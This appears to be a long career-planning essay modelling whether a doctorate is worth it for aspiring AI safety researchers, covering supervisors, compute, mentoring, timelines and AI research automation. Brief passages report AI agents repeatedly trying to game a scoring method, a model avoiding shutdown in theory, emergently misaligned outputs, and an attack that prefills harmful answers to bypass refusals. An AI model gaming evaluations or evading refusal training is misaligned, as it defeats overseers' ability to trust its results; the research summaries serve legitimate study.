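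Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so databases of journal articles often miss it. A study at Berkeley avoided this problem by asking doctoral students in the mathematical, physical and computer sciences whether they had submitted a paper in the past year. According to *Postdocs as Key to Faculty Diversity*, 42% of white and Asian-American men had submitted one, compared with 32% of women and 23% of students from underrepresented minorities. The differences were larger still in electrical engineering and computer science, so a department's average may be a poor estimate for some of its students.

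Few students write these papers alone. Larivière found in *On the shoulders of students?* that doctoral students contributed to about 30% of the papers that Quebec's universities published in natural science and engineering between 2000 and 2007. Around 99% of the students' papers in those fields had more than one author, and these papers tended to have more authors than other papers, as if the student were an extra member of the team. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a median of four contributors per project in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

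A student who contributes equally to one four-person paper a year has therefore done about a quarter of a paper's work. That doesn't make p equal to a quarter, because a company researcher shares credit with colleagues too. None of these studies compared students' output with that of similar people who took a job instead, which is the comparison an applicant needs. Larivière came closest by comparing students with professors. In natural science and engineering, a professor was about twice as likely as a doctoral student to have published at least one paper during the period.

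### Safety research by students

Some doctoral students have done work that other safety researchers took up. Alex Turner wrote his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), at Oregon State University. He proved that, in a class of simplified environments, most goals give an ideally rational agent a reason to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. He also tested discouraging this by penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

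Collin Burns was in the second year of his doctorate at Berkeley when he and three colleagues released *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They looked for a pattern inside a language model that indicates whether a statement is true, without relying on the model's output. Their method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. On average, its answers to yes-or-no questions were slightly more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked directly.

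A more recent example is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which Xiangyu Qi wrote with colleagues while he was a doctoral student at Princeton. They found that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly changes the first few words of its answers. If an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the chatbot will often continue it. The team made their models more resistant by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The paper won an award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its experiments used models small enough for a university to run.

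Daniel Tan, a doctoral student at University College London, was a lead author on *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The team released the paper in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. Other researchers built on it for most of the eleven months in between, so slow peer review needn't delay the use of a result.

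All four examples are unusually successful, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary student produces. Most of the *Emergent Misalignment* team worked outside universities, so Tan might have made the same contribution without being enrolled, and such a paper would count equally on both sides of the comparison. An applicant can better estimate p for a particular programme by looking up what a prospective supervisor's last five or six students had finished by the end of their second and fourth years, including the little-known students.

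### Computing power and access to models

Universities have far less computing power than AI companies. Most AI systems are trained and run on chips called GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power online. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 of the best GPUs then available, and Meta announced in the same week that it would buy 350,000.

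Few universities now try to build the most advanced AI systems. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable 2025 models in Stanford's AI Index, according to *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). A student who wants to study how the largest models change during training will probably have to do it at a company or wait for one to share the data.

However, an employer's total number of chips exaggerates the difference for an individual. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compares papers on language technology from the same year, conference and subject area. Those with at least one industry author reported 84.8% more GPU capacity than the others. That advantage is large, but far smaller than the thousandfold difference between Meta's order and Princeton's.

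Company researchers also have to compete with their colleagues for chips. Andrew Dai left Google after concluding that he would never get enough computing power there to improve how AI systems understand images, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Current and former employees said that high-priority projects, such as improving Google's main model, got most of the capacity. Someone whose direct path is a job at such a company would need to know how much of that capacity a junior safety researcher would get.

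The more than 500 AI researchers who answered the survey in *Resource Democratization* worried more about finding skilled people and good data than about computing power. Academics and company researchers mostly gave similar answers. This may be partly because researchers choose projects that fit the computing power they have. If so, the survey would miss research that nobody at a university attempted because it needed too much computing power.

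How much this lowers p depends on the research question. A theorist needs hardly any computing power. A student who studies how models work internally can use one with published weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Students can often pay to experiment on a company's own models, as Betley, Tan and colleagues did when they retrained GPT-4o through an OpenAI service. But customers can't see the weights of these models, and employees may get to examine a new one months before anyone outside the company can use it.

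An applicant could represent these limits in the sample profile by lowering every year's p by a fifth. The simple average then falls to 0.40, and with an even spread over ten years the break-even multiplier rises from 2.61 to 2.89.

Public computing resources may help students who start in 2027. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation announced a centre to coordinate its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. The British government plans to make its AI Research Resource twenty times as large by 2030 as it was in 2025 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). If that happens on time, someone who starts a British doctorate in 2027 would get the full benefit only near the end of the degree. In America, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about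 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, so a student at another university may find them harder to use.

### Finding a supervisor for an unusual question

Students in science and engineering seldom choose a topic alone. Larivière describes a survey of 104 graduate students in Quebec in which supervisors had helped define the research project in more than 92% of cases, and in 95% of cases in applied science and engineering. A supervisor's help can keep a beginner out of a hopeless project, and it doesn't lower p if the supervisor cares about the same problems. But a student whose supervisor has a grant for something else may spend years on work with little connection to safety.

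In the sample profile, this choice matters more than computing power. If the student has the same time for research each year, but 80% of the research matters for safety from the first day, as on the direct path, the simple average of p rises to 0.68. With an even spread over ten years, the break-even multiplier then falls to 2.04. If only 20% of the research matters throughout, average p is 0.17 and the multiplier is 3.51, even though the department, stipend and length of the degree could be the same in both cases.

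Experiments on current language models now fit easily into many machine learning groups. A student with a more speculative idea about how to align future systems will find fewer supervisors. In an online discussion about funding such students, one commenter knew roughly a dozen of the professors on a public list of academics interested in existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end humanity's prospects), and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. Another participant would recommend three or four people from the list, if they agreed from the start that the student could publish little or nothing. The same participant thought about ten more weren't obviously a bad choice. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that a student with an unusual question should agree on it with a specific supervisor before accepting a place.

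Supervisors may also become scarcer. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) worries about AI companies drawing professors and students away from universities. If a supervisor leaves halfway through a doctorate, the student may have to change topic to suit whoever takes over.

Corsini and colleagues found that French doctoral students published about 0.12 fewer papers on average for each additional student who shared their supervisor. Students whose supervisor had already graduated more than seven others published 0.55 fewer papers than those whose supervisor was new to the job. A supervisor's first few students may get more attention, but the difference could also arise because different kinds of students choose different supervisors. Students also published more when their supervisor published a lot. A young professor with a strong research record and a small group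 may therefore be a better choice for someone in a hurry than a famous professor with fifteen students.

Reviewers have a less direct influence. They may ask for another comparison or a larger experiment, and they tend to prefer questions that their field already recognises. Some of the work done to satisfy them makes the research more reliable, and a respected paper can persuade other academics to listen to a student's later work on safety. Only the work that improves neither the result nor its chances of being used should lower p.

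### What can raise student output

With the right supervisor, a student can have more freedom than most employees. Funding often lasts several years, so the student has less need to apply for a new grant every few months or to drop a project because a company has changed its plans. A student can also usually publish, whereas an employer may keep a result secret. If the direct path is a job where only one company would see the work, a student's paper on the same subject might do more good, and the estimate of p should include that.

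Years of freedom to explore are less useful if AI is changing quickly. In the 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Anthropic researcher Sohl-Dickstein advises people who expect only two to five more years of useful intellectual work to choose ambitious, targeted collaborations that they can finish quickly. If a project would take longer than AI takes to improve substantially, he says, it is better to wait and do it with a newer model. He regrets that this counts against slow, independent exploration, which is what many people hope to get from a doctorate.

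*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reports a median project length of 123 days. At that pace, a student could finish several projects during a five-year degree and choose each one in light of the latest models. That would work less well for someone whose thesis depends on a single large system or a difficult proof.

Internships can make up for some of what a university lacks, and can also lead to a job. If the student in the sample profile spends three months of the third year at a company, working on safety at the same rate as on the direct path, that year's p rises from 0.60 to 0.70. An internship on an unrelated product would lower p.

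AI research tools speed up students and everyone else. Sohl-Dickstein recommends using them to develop ideas, write code, analyse results and get comments on drafts. In 2025 he compared Anthropic's model Claude to an inept but knowledgeable and eager graduate student, and expected the comparison to be out of date within a year. If such tools make a student and an employee both twice as fast, p doesn't change. p rises if the tools help most with work that a company would have given to an engineer, since a student often has no engineer to ask. It falls if companies give their staff better models, or far more use of them, than a university can afford.

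### When the alternative is weak

So far, the direct path has been a job with plenty of time for safety research, but many applicants have no such offer. One unit now stands for a year in such a job. The student in the sample profile averages 0.5 units a year. For an applicant who would otherwise work as an ordinary software engineer and do safety research one day a week, the direct path yields about 0.2 units a year and p is 2.5. For someone who could get enough funding to work independently for half of each year, p is about 1.

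If p is at least 1, the student hasn't fallen behind by graduation, so the doctorate is at least as good as the alternative on any timeline, provided the graduate multiplier is also at least 1. An applicant who expects transformative AI very soon and has no route into safety work could therefore have a better case for a doctorate than one who expects it later and has a good job offer.

Assuming that a weak alternative will last can make this case look stronger than it is. Someone who doesn't find a safety job this year can keep applying. Suppose they spend two years as a software engineer, producing 0.2 units a year, then move into a full-time safety job. Over five years, they would produce 3.4 units and the student 2.5, so p is 0.74 before allowing for the deadline. If the deadline is spread evenly over ten years, p is 0.75. The weighting makes almost no difference in this case because both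 paths start slowly.

The graduate multiplier has to use the same alternative, in this example someone with three years of experience in a safety job by 2032. Applying for safety jobs and fellowships alongside doctoral programmes would replace much of this guesswork with offers by the spring.

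## Estimate what the training adds after graduation

Most of the examples so far use a graduate multiplier, m, of 1.5. Applicants will find m harder to estimate than p, because nobody can watch the same person spend the same five years both in a doctorate and in a job. People who have supervised or hired young researchers disagree about what the training adds, and AI systems are taking over some of the work that doctoral students learn to do.

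### Compare the graduate with an experienced colleague

Suppose a graduate in 2032 does twice as much useful research per year as they could have done in 2027. They would also have improved in a job, so m is less than 2. If they had become 10% more productive each year in that job, they would be 1.61 times as productive by 2032, which makes m 2 / 1.61, or about 1.24.

For some people m is below 1. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue for doctorates in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, but don't think they are the best preparation for most jobs in the field. They advise people who want to be very good at running experiments to join a strong team as research engineers, where they will learn this faster. A doctorate also adds little for people who go into communications, project management or operations.

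### Skill, credential and contacts

A doctorate can make someone better at research, help them get a particular job, and introduce them to people who will use their results. Estimating these effects separately helps because the direct path may provide some but not others.

The credential matters most for university careers. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, says that professors need a doctorate, that the degree can give people more credibility in AI governance, and that it may help them rise in some organisations. In machine learning, though, employers mainly want evidence of good work. A doctorate gives students time to build that evidence, but people also build it through engineering jobs, internships and independent research.

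Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, has no degree beyond a bachelor's. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called a paper a "portable credential" because a good one counts no matter where someone wrote it. A doctorate from a prestigious group makes employers more likely to look at someone's work, but it often matters little if the person already has a good research record. He said AI companies look for proven research experience and engineering skill. One engineering skill, navigating a huge codebase that hundreds of colleagues are changing, is hard to learn outside a technology company.

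Gleave and his co-authors note that most research leads in industry seem to have doctorates. The essay against doctorates replies that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Both can be true, and neither gives a value for m. Suppose 80% of research leads have doctorates. If 80% of the people who tried to become leads also have one, the degree made no visible difference. If only 50% of them do, people with doctorates succeeded four times as often as people without. An applicant would need to know what percentage of the people who tried have doctorates, and neither side gives that figure.

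Other career figures have the same limitation. Nanda's interviewer said Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years, seven of whom were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Nanda selects people who already work well on their own, and the figure doesn't separate those with doctorates from those without. CRA's figures on new computing PhDs show where graduates went but not whether they needed the degree to get there.

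The value of contacts depends on where the person wants their work to have an effect. A doctoral student meets professors and other students, and learns to write papers that the wider machine learning community will read. An employee of an AI company hears about safety problems as they arise and knows the people who could fix them. Students can get some of this through internships and conferences, but this is harder at a university far from other safety researchers.

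### Learning to choose the question

The strongest argument for a high m is that doctorates produce research leads. A research lead comes up with ideas, picks the best, decides what to do when results come in, and can direct others. Gleave and colleagues consider such people one of the main shortages in AI safety, though they give no count of vacancies. Their essay mostly gives the views of Gleave, who did a doctorate at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that develops new safety research programmes.

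They compare learning this skill to training a model on data. A researcher has to try many ideas and find out which ones fail. Testing one can easily take six months, so someone working alone might learn from ten projects in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether an idea is promising. A student who brings a new idea to a meeting each week could hear more than 200 such judgements in those five years, along with the reasons for them. The student can also learn to predict what other professors and senior students would think, and will eventually start to disagree with some of them.

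A doctorate also gives the student three to five years of funding, which is enough to try at least two ambitious research programmes. Advisers have a reason to help, because other academics judge them partly by how well their students do. Independent researchers usually lack a mentor, and Gleave and his co-authors think most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. Employees often work on questions their manager chose. Safety non-profits also tend to have set programmes, and their staff may be too junior to be good mentors.

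Nanda partly agrees, although he joked that the most important reason for his early success was not wasting five years on a doctorate. He thinks the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a doctorate is often a better place to learn how. Students can usually work on whatever they want, while managers in industry are less likely to allow this. Students who get little help can learn to set their own direction, but some do badly without support. Gleave thinks students should ideally get both freedom and frequent criticism, but many programmes offer only one.

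Gleave and his co-authors also point out that a doctorate, by default, teaches someone to predict whether a project will work, but very little about whether the result would matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere unless people around them care about the subject. The quality of mentoring varies a lot, and some students waste their freedom on low-risk, minor projects. If existing approaches to safety are roughly sufficient, the field may need people who can carry them out more than people with new research agendas.

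By one estimate, becoming a research lead takes about five years. That makes the goal unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, and much more attractive if it is ten years away, which leaves about five years to contribute. But this assumes the arrival date is certain. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the graduate has only 1.25 useful years on average.

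An applicant can turn this argument into a value of m by estimating the chance of becoming a research lead on each path. Suppose a lead's work is worth three times as much as another researcher's, and a doctorate doubles the person's chance of becoming a lead from 15% to 30%:

- graduate: 0.30 × 3 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.60
- direct path: 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.30
- m = 1.60 / 1.30 = 1.23

If a lead's work is worth ten times as much, m rises to 1.57. No matter how valuable leads are, m can't go above 2, because the doctorate only doubles the chance of becoming one. The case for a high m therefore depends at least as much on how many graduates become leads as on how much the field needs leads.

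### Better mentors elsewhere

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also says people learn fastest with frequent feedback, but questions whether a doctorate provides it. Projects last months or years, and students may not find out whether one succeeded until long after they finish. Many students work alone and see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their subject. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from.

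This author is also less impressed by academics' judgement about which problems matter. The author argues that people inside a company learn what is going wrong and what evidence would change a decision-maker's mind, while academics may invent a problem, convince themselves it matters, and spend years on it. The author is less sure that these criticisms apply outside Germany. The essay also lists developing research taste, or judgement about which questions and experiments to pursue, as one of the good reasons to do a doctorate. Students develop it by having ideas and watching some of them fail, which they can't do if a boss always tells them what to work on.

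One critic of Gleave's essay went further, saying that many doctorates teach bad methods and a style of writing meant to sound clever. The critic thought that someone who could only work with an adviser who taught this way would learn more in almost any other job. Someone replied that even ordinary programmes are useful because they drill students in basic habits, such as repeating an experiment and reporting how uncertain the result is, and that safety researchers without such training or a close mentor often skip these steps.

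Much of this disagreement comes from people picturing different supervisors and employers. The essay against doctorates argues that having a great mentor matters more than the kind of institution. Nanda says the differences between teams are usually larger than those between universities and companies. He also warns that famous professors are often the worst supervisors, because they are busy and good researchers aren't necessarily patient with students. Gleave and colleagues would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

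An applicant should therefore estimate m for a specific offer. Current students can say how often they see the supervisor and what they have learned, and junior employees can say the same about their manager.

### Could a doctorate triple someone's output?

In the discussion of Gleave's essay, another reader thought a doctorate could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, reasoning that a small number of people or projects account for much of the total value of research. With an m of 3 and a p of 0.5, a doctorate finished on time would be worthwhile even if the deadline were equally likely to fall at any point in ten years, which requires an m of 2.5.

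Heavy tails make a tripling easier to imagine. Among 100 researchers ranked by the value of their work, one might move from the middle to about 14th place. If output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the move would raise that person's output by about a third. If the logarithm of output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a heavy tail, the same move would triple it. Choosing better questions could be enough to achieve this, without working three times as fast.

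But large differences between researchers don't show that training caused them. Some may be more talented, luckier or earlier to a promising subject. Nanda attributes most of his success to luck, including starting to study the inner workings of AI models when few others did and interest was growing quickly. Someone who spends five years elsewhere might miss an opportunity like that.

Training can also raise the average value of projects while leaving many graduates without a major success. Suppose one project in twenty is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary one, and training raises that share to three in twenty. The average project becomes about 2.7 times as valuable, but a graduate who completes five projects before the deadline still has a 44% chance of having no major success. A few impressive or disappointing graduates therefore provide very little evidence about m.

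#### Selection and training

Comparing all graduates with everyone else can overstate the effect of training, because universities choose students who already seem likely to be good researchers. If those students would have been twice as productive as other people even without a doctorate, and the doctorate makes them 1.5 times as productive as they would have been, graduates will be three times as productive as non-graduates. Treating that whole ratio as the effect of training gives an m of 3 when the true value is 1.5.

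Dropping out can distort the comparison in either direction. Students whose research goes badly may leave, which makes the remaining graduates look better. But some excellent students also leave for good jobs. For example, Nanda persuaded one student who had already done outstanding research to join his team a few years before finishing the doctorate. Counting such people as non-graduates makes the degree look less useful than it was.

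A fairer comparison would follow people with similar records and offers, some of whom chose a doctorate and some a job. Prospective supervisors may know what happened to applicants who declined their offers. They will remember only a few cases, and those applicants may have had better alternatives, but this comparison would still be closer to the applicant's choice than comparing graduates with the general public.

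Without better evidence, 3 looks optimistic. For someone who wants to be a research lead and has found a good supervisor, it seems sensible to try values between about 1.1 and 2 and see whether the decision changes.

### What AI systems already do in research

All these estimates come from research in which people did most of the work. Someone who starts in September 2027 will graduate into a different job if AI systems keep improving.

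In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of tasks under close direction. None of it had reached AL5.

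Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work, so these figures are a self-assessment. They also cover AI development in general, and safety research may be easier or harder to automate.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a fuller AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also notes. A student who starts in September 2027 would be six months into the degree by then.

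METR's investigation of Anthropic, which strongly influenced the November forecasts, found a similar division of work between people and AI. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that the company as a whole sped up by a factor of about two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence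 comes from tasks with clear answers.

In one experiment on safety research, Anthropic asked nine autonomous copies of Claude to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the stronger model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

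The Decoder's *claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the scoring instead of solving the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the task suited automation unusually well and that most alignment problems are much harder to define and measure. Someone still has to recognize when a high score means little, and a good doctorate teaches that skill.

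### Will judgement keep its value?

If AI systems take over experiments before they can choose good questions, choosing questions will take up a larger share of a researcher's time. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent running experiments and two spent choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, two of which are still spent choosing and interpreting. The effect on m depends on what the graduate learned.

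| What the training does | m before the speed-up | m after the speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halves the time spent on experiments | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Halves the time spent on choosing and interpreting | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Makes each project worth 50% more | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A graduate whose main advantage was the speed of running experiments loses most of that advantage, while one who makes decisions faster gains. In the third row, m doesn't change, but everyone finishes more than three times as many projects, so each year of better choices adds more than it used to. This is the best argument for expecting a research lead's training to become more valuable.

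AI systems may learn to make these choices too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best in April 2026.

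These numbers don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the person had made a poor choice, and a version of Claude was the judge. The models also chose a next step within a project, which is easier than deciding which project would matter in five years. But the models improved noticeably in five months. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose good problems.

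This could take longer than automating code, partly because feedback is slow. Nanda says people can tell within minutes or hours whether code works, but may need months to learn whether a project was a good idea. It can take years to learn whether a project helped make AI safer. AI developers face the same delay when they try to train or test a system's judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring what the systems can do is already becoming more difficult.

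By Gleave's account, a doctorate trains people to predict whether an idea will work, a skill that becomes less important if an AI system can test the idea overnight. Fast experiments would also give people outside universities some of the feedback that used to require a mentor. In 2025, Nanda was already advising newcomers to use AI systems to learn a field and get criticism of their work. Deciding what would make AI safer may stay difficult for longer, but doctoral students have to make a special effort to learn how to do it.

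### If the advantage fades

An applicant can allow for automation by letting m change after graduation. Suppose m is 1.5 at graduation and falls steadily to 1 over the next five years. It averages 1.25 over that period, so the graduate gains 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 units and has no advantage afterward. With p at 0.5, the student gave up 2.5 units during the degree, so the graduate never makes up the loss, even if the deadline never comes.

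When the deadline is uncertain, each year's extra output, m − 1, has to be multiplied by S(t). The next table shows the doctorate's lead over the direct path, in units, with p at 0.5. The last column gives the p at which the two would tie if m falls.

| Deadline | m stays at 1.5 | m falls from 1.5 to 1 in five years | p needed to tie if m falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certain, year 10 | 0.00 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
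| Evenly spread over 10 years | −1.25 | −1.46 | 0.89 |
| Greenblatt's shares, ending in 2044 | −0.05 | −1.28 | 0.83 |
| 60% short worlds, 40% long worlds | +1.25 | −1.38 | 0.82 |
| Constant yearly risk, median 10 years | +2.99 | −1.32 | 0.81 |

The chance of a late deadline can justify the doctorate if m stays at 1.5, but it hardly helps if m falls, because the graduate has no advantage left in the later years. The doctorate is then justified only if the student does about four-fifths as much useful research during the degree as they would have done in a job, or starts their career with a much higher m. In the 60/40 example, m would have to be about 2.4 at graduation, and with an even spread over ten years it would have to be 3.25.

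The result changes if judgement becomes more valuable. Suppose m rises from 1.11 to 1.56 over the five years after graduation, as it could for someone trained to make better decisions faster, and then stays there. In the 60/40 example, the doctorate is then about 1.0 unit ahead, almost as much as with a constant m of 1.5. The doctorate could therefore be the better choice for a student who learns to choose experiments but not for one who learns to run them, even if both have the same timelines and the same output during the degree.

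Automation also changes the value of each year of work. If AI tools double everyone's output after 2032, the graduate's extra 1.25 units become 2.5, and the two paths tie if the deadline falls in year ten or later. The gain will be smaller if AI-assisted research leaves fewer useful problems for each person to solve. An applicant whose deadline is the date when AI replaces human researchers should apply the decline in m only to the years before that date, since the survival curve already removes the years after it.

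The table may still overstate the doctorate's value, because it assumes that the decline begins at graduation, and AI systems will also improve during the degree. If a doctorate would give someone an m of 1.5 in 2027 but only 1 by 2032, the student has no advantage even at graduation, and the two paths have equal value only if p is 1.

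## Plan for leaving early, and compare shorter routes

The calculations so far omit the option to leave early, which makes starting a doctorate less risky. Some shorter programmes offer part of the same training, and a few take only three or four months.

### Leave when something better comes up

Neel Nanda thinks many people wrongly assume that they have to finish a doctorate. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it as a place to learn and gain skills. If a serious organisation offers a student a research job that the student expects to go better than the doctorate, he thinks the degree has served its purpose and the student should leave. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had found it hard to imagine that four to six years on a thesis could be the best move for anyone who could get a research job another way, but a student who is willing to leave early isn't committing to that long.

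Josh Engels was the student Nanda persuaded to leave early. He was in Max Tegmark's group at MIT, studying how AI models work internally. He now works on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile on the website of the research fellowship MATS.

Nanda admits he is very biased about this case, since he was hiring. Engels's case shows that an unfinished doctorate can be enough for someone who has used it to do outstanding work, but it doesn't show how likely an applicant is to get such an offer. The American completion figures don't help either, because they don't separate people who left for something better from people who gave up.

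### Applying is cheap

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a forum post from late 2024, makes a similar argument about applications. It was written for junior safety researchers who had recently finished a short training programme and had no firm plans. Someone in that position may not know whether they want a doctorate, or even a research career, but if they miss the December 2026 deadlines, they usually can't start in America before September 2028. The post's author applied while unsure, received a few good offers and became enthusiastic only over the following year.

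The author estimates that applying takes at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for careful applications to many departments. Each application costs around $80. One reader asked two chatbots, which estimated about 40 to 60 hours for a single university. Another reader, who had once applied in two weeks and received an offer, thought this was far too high. Most of the work goes into the first application, because the references and much of the statement can be reused. A chemist disagreed and thought that tailoring each application had led to more offers.

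If applying takes two weeks of full-time work, it uses about 0.04 units. In the 60/40 example, a doctorate with a graduate multiplier of 1.5 is 1.25 units ahead, so applying is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of leading to a doctorate that good. Many applicants can expect better odds, though someone without research experience or strong references may not.

The post's case for enrolling is strongest for someone who would otherwise do independent research on short grants. The author doesn't argue that people with other good options should accept a place.

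### What the option to leave is worth

In the 60/40 example, the doctorate needs a multiplier of 1.31 to break even when p is 0.5. Suppose the student finds out at the end of year two whether the deadline falls in the first ten years (a short world) or in the following twenty (a long one). They stay and graduate if the world is long, but if it is short they leave and do one unit of research a year from then on, the same rate as on the direct path.

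The short worlds contain 5 useful years on average, of which 1.8 fall in the first two years of the degree and 3.2 come later. The student's choices in those worlds are worth:

- leaving after two years: 0.5 × 1.8 + 3.2 = 4.1 units
- staying to graduate: 0.5 × 3.75 + 1.25m = 1.875 + 1.25m units

Staying is better only if m is above about 1.78. If m is lower, the student should leave in the short worlds, and the plan as a whole is worth:

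0.6 × 4.1 + 0.4 × (2.5 + 15m) = 3.46 + 6m

The direct path is worth 11 units, so the break-even multiplier is 7.54 / 6, or about 1.26.

The option to leave early lowers the break-even multiplier only slightly, from 1.31 to 1.26, because most of the doctorate's value comes from the long worlds, where the student stays anyway. It changes the initial decision only for someone whose multiplier is between those values. With m at 1.5, the option adds 0.21 units, equal to about eleven weeks of work on the direct path.

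Timing matters more, as the next table shows.

| When the student finds out | Break-even m | In a short world, stay only if m is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before starting | 1.17 | 2.50 |
| End of year 1 | 1.21 | 2.12 |
| End of year 2 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| End of year 3 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| End of year 4 | 1.31 | 1.22 |

By the end of year four, so little work remains that the student should usually finish even in a short world. The same reasoning applies earlier if the first two years are mostly courses. The imaginary student in the year-by-year estimate, whose output rises from 0.2 to 0.7, should stay after year two if m is above about 1.53, because the least productive years are over.

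The calculation also assumes that a student who leaves is as productive as someone who has spent those two years in a job. The break-even multiplier is 1.29 if the leaver is 10% less productive, and 1.22 if the doctorate has already made them 10% more productive.

#### A better offer is worth more than a better forecast

Nanda's advice concerns job offers, which can add much more value than learning about timelines. Suppose the student gets a job offer at the end of year two, before they know which kind of world they are in. With m at 1.5, leaving is better if they would do at least 24% more useful research in that job than on the original direct path. If the job immediately raised their output by 50%, leaving would bring the total to 14.6 units, compared with 12.25 for finishing the degree. Even a 10% chance of such an offer adds slightly more value than learning for certain which kind of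 world they are in.

People with jobs receive better offers too, so only the offers that the doctorate makes possible should count in its favour. A student who produces good work in the first two years and shows it to possible employers may receive such offers, but one who spends those years on courses and an unrelated project probably won't.

#### Starting work first

Someone on the direct path can also switch, by working for two years and then enrolling only if the deadline turns out to be late. With the same perfect information and m at 1.5, that plan is worth 12.6 units, slightly more than the 12.46 for starting the doctorate now and leaving if the deadline turns out to be early. Starting the doctorate first is better only if m is above about 1.7.

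The difference is small enough that practical matters can decide the choice. Two years in a safety job could strengthen an application and help someone choose a better supervisor. But they might find it hard to go back to a student's income, and they would have to apply nearly a year before starting.

### Nobody announces which world it is

In reality, students learn about the deadline gradually and make many mistakes along the way. They would have trouble telling a deadline in year nine from one in year eleven. A student who reacted to every new forecast might also leave just before the forecasts shifted to a later date.

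Suppose the evidence at the end of year two points to the right group of worlds 80% of the time. With m at 1.5, a student who leaves whenever it points to a short world expects 11.9 units, less than the 12.25 from always staying. Leaving by mistake loses much more than leaving correctly gains, because in a long world the student gives up decades of better research. If the deadline hasn't passed by the end of year two, the student should be at least 93% sure of a short world before leaving for that reason alone. With m at 1.3, about 80% is enough.

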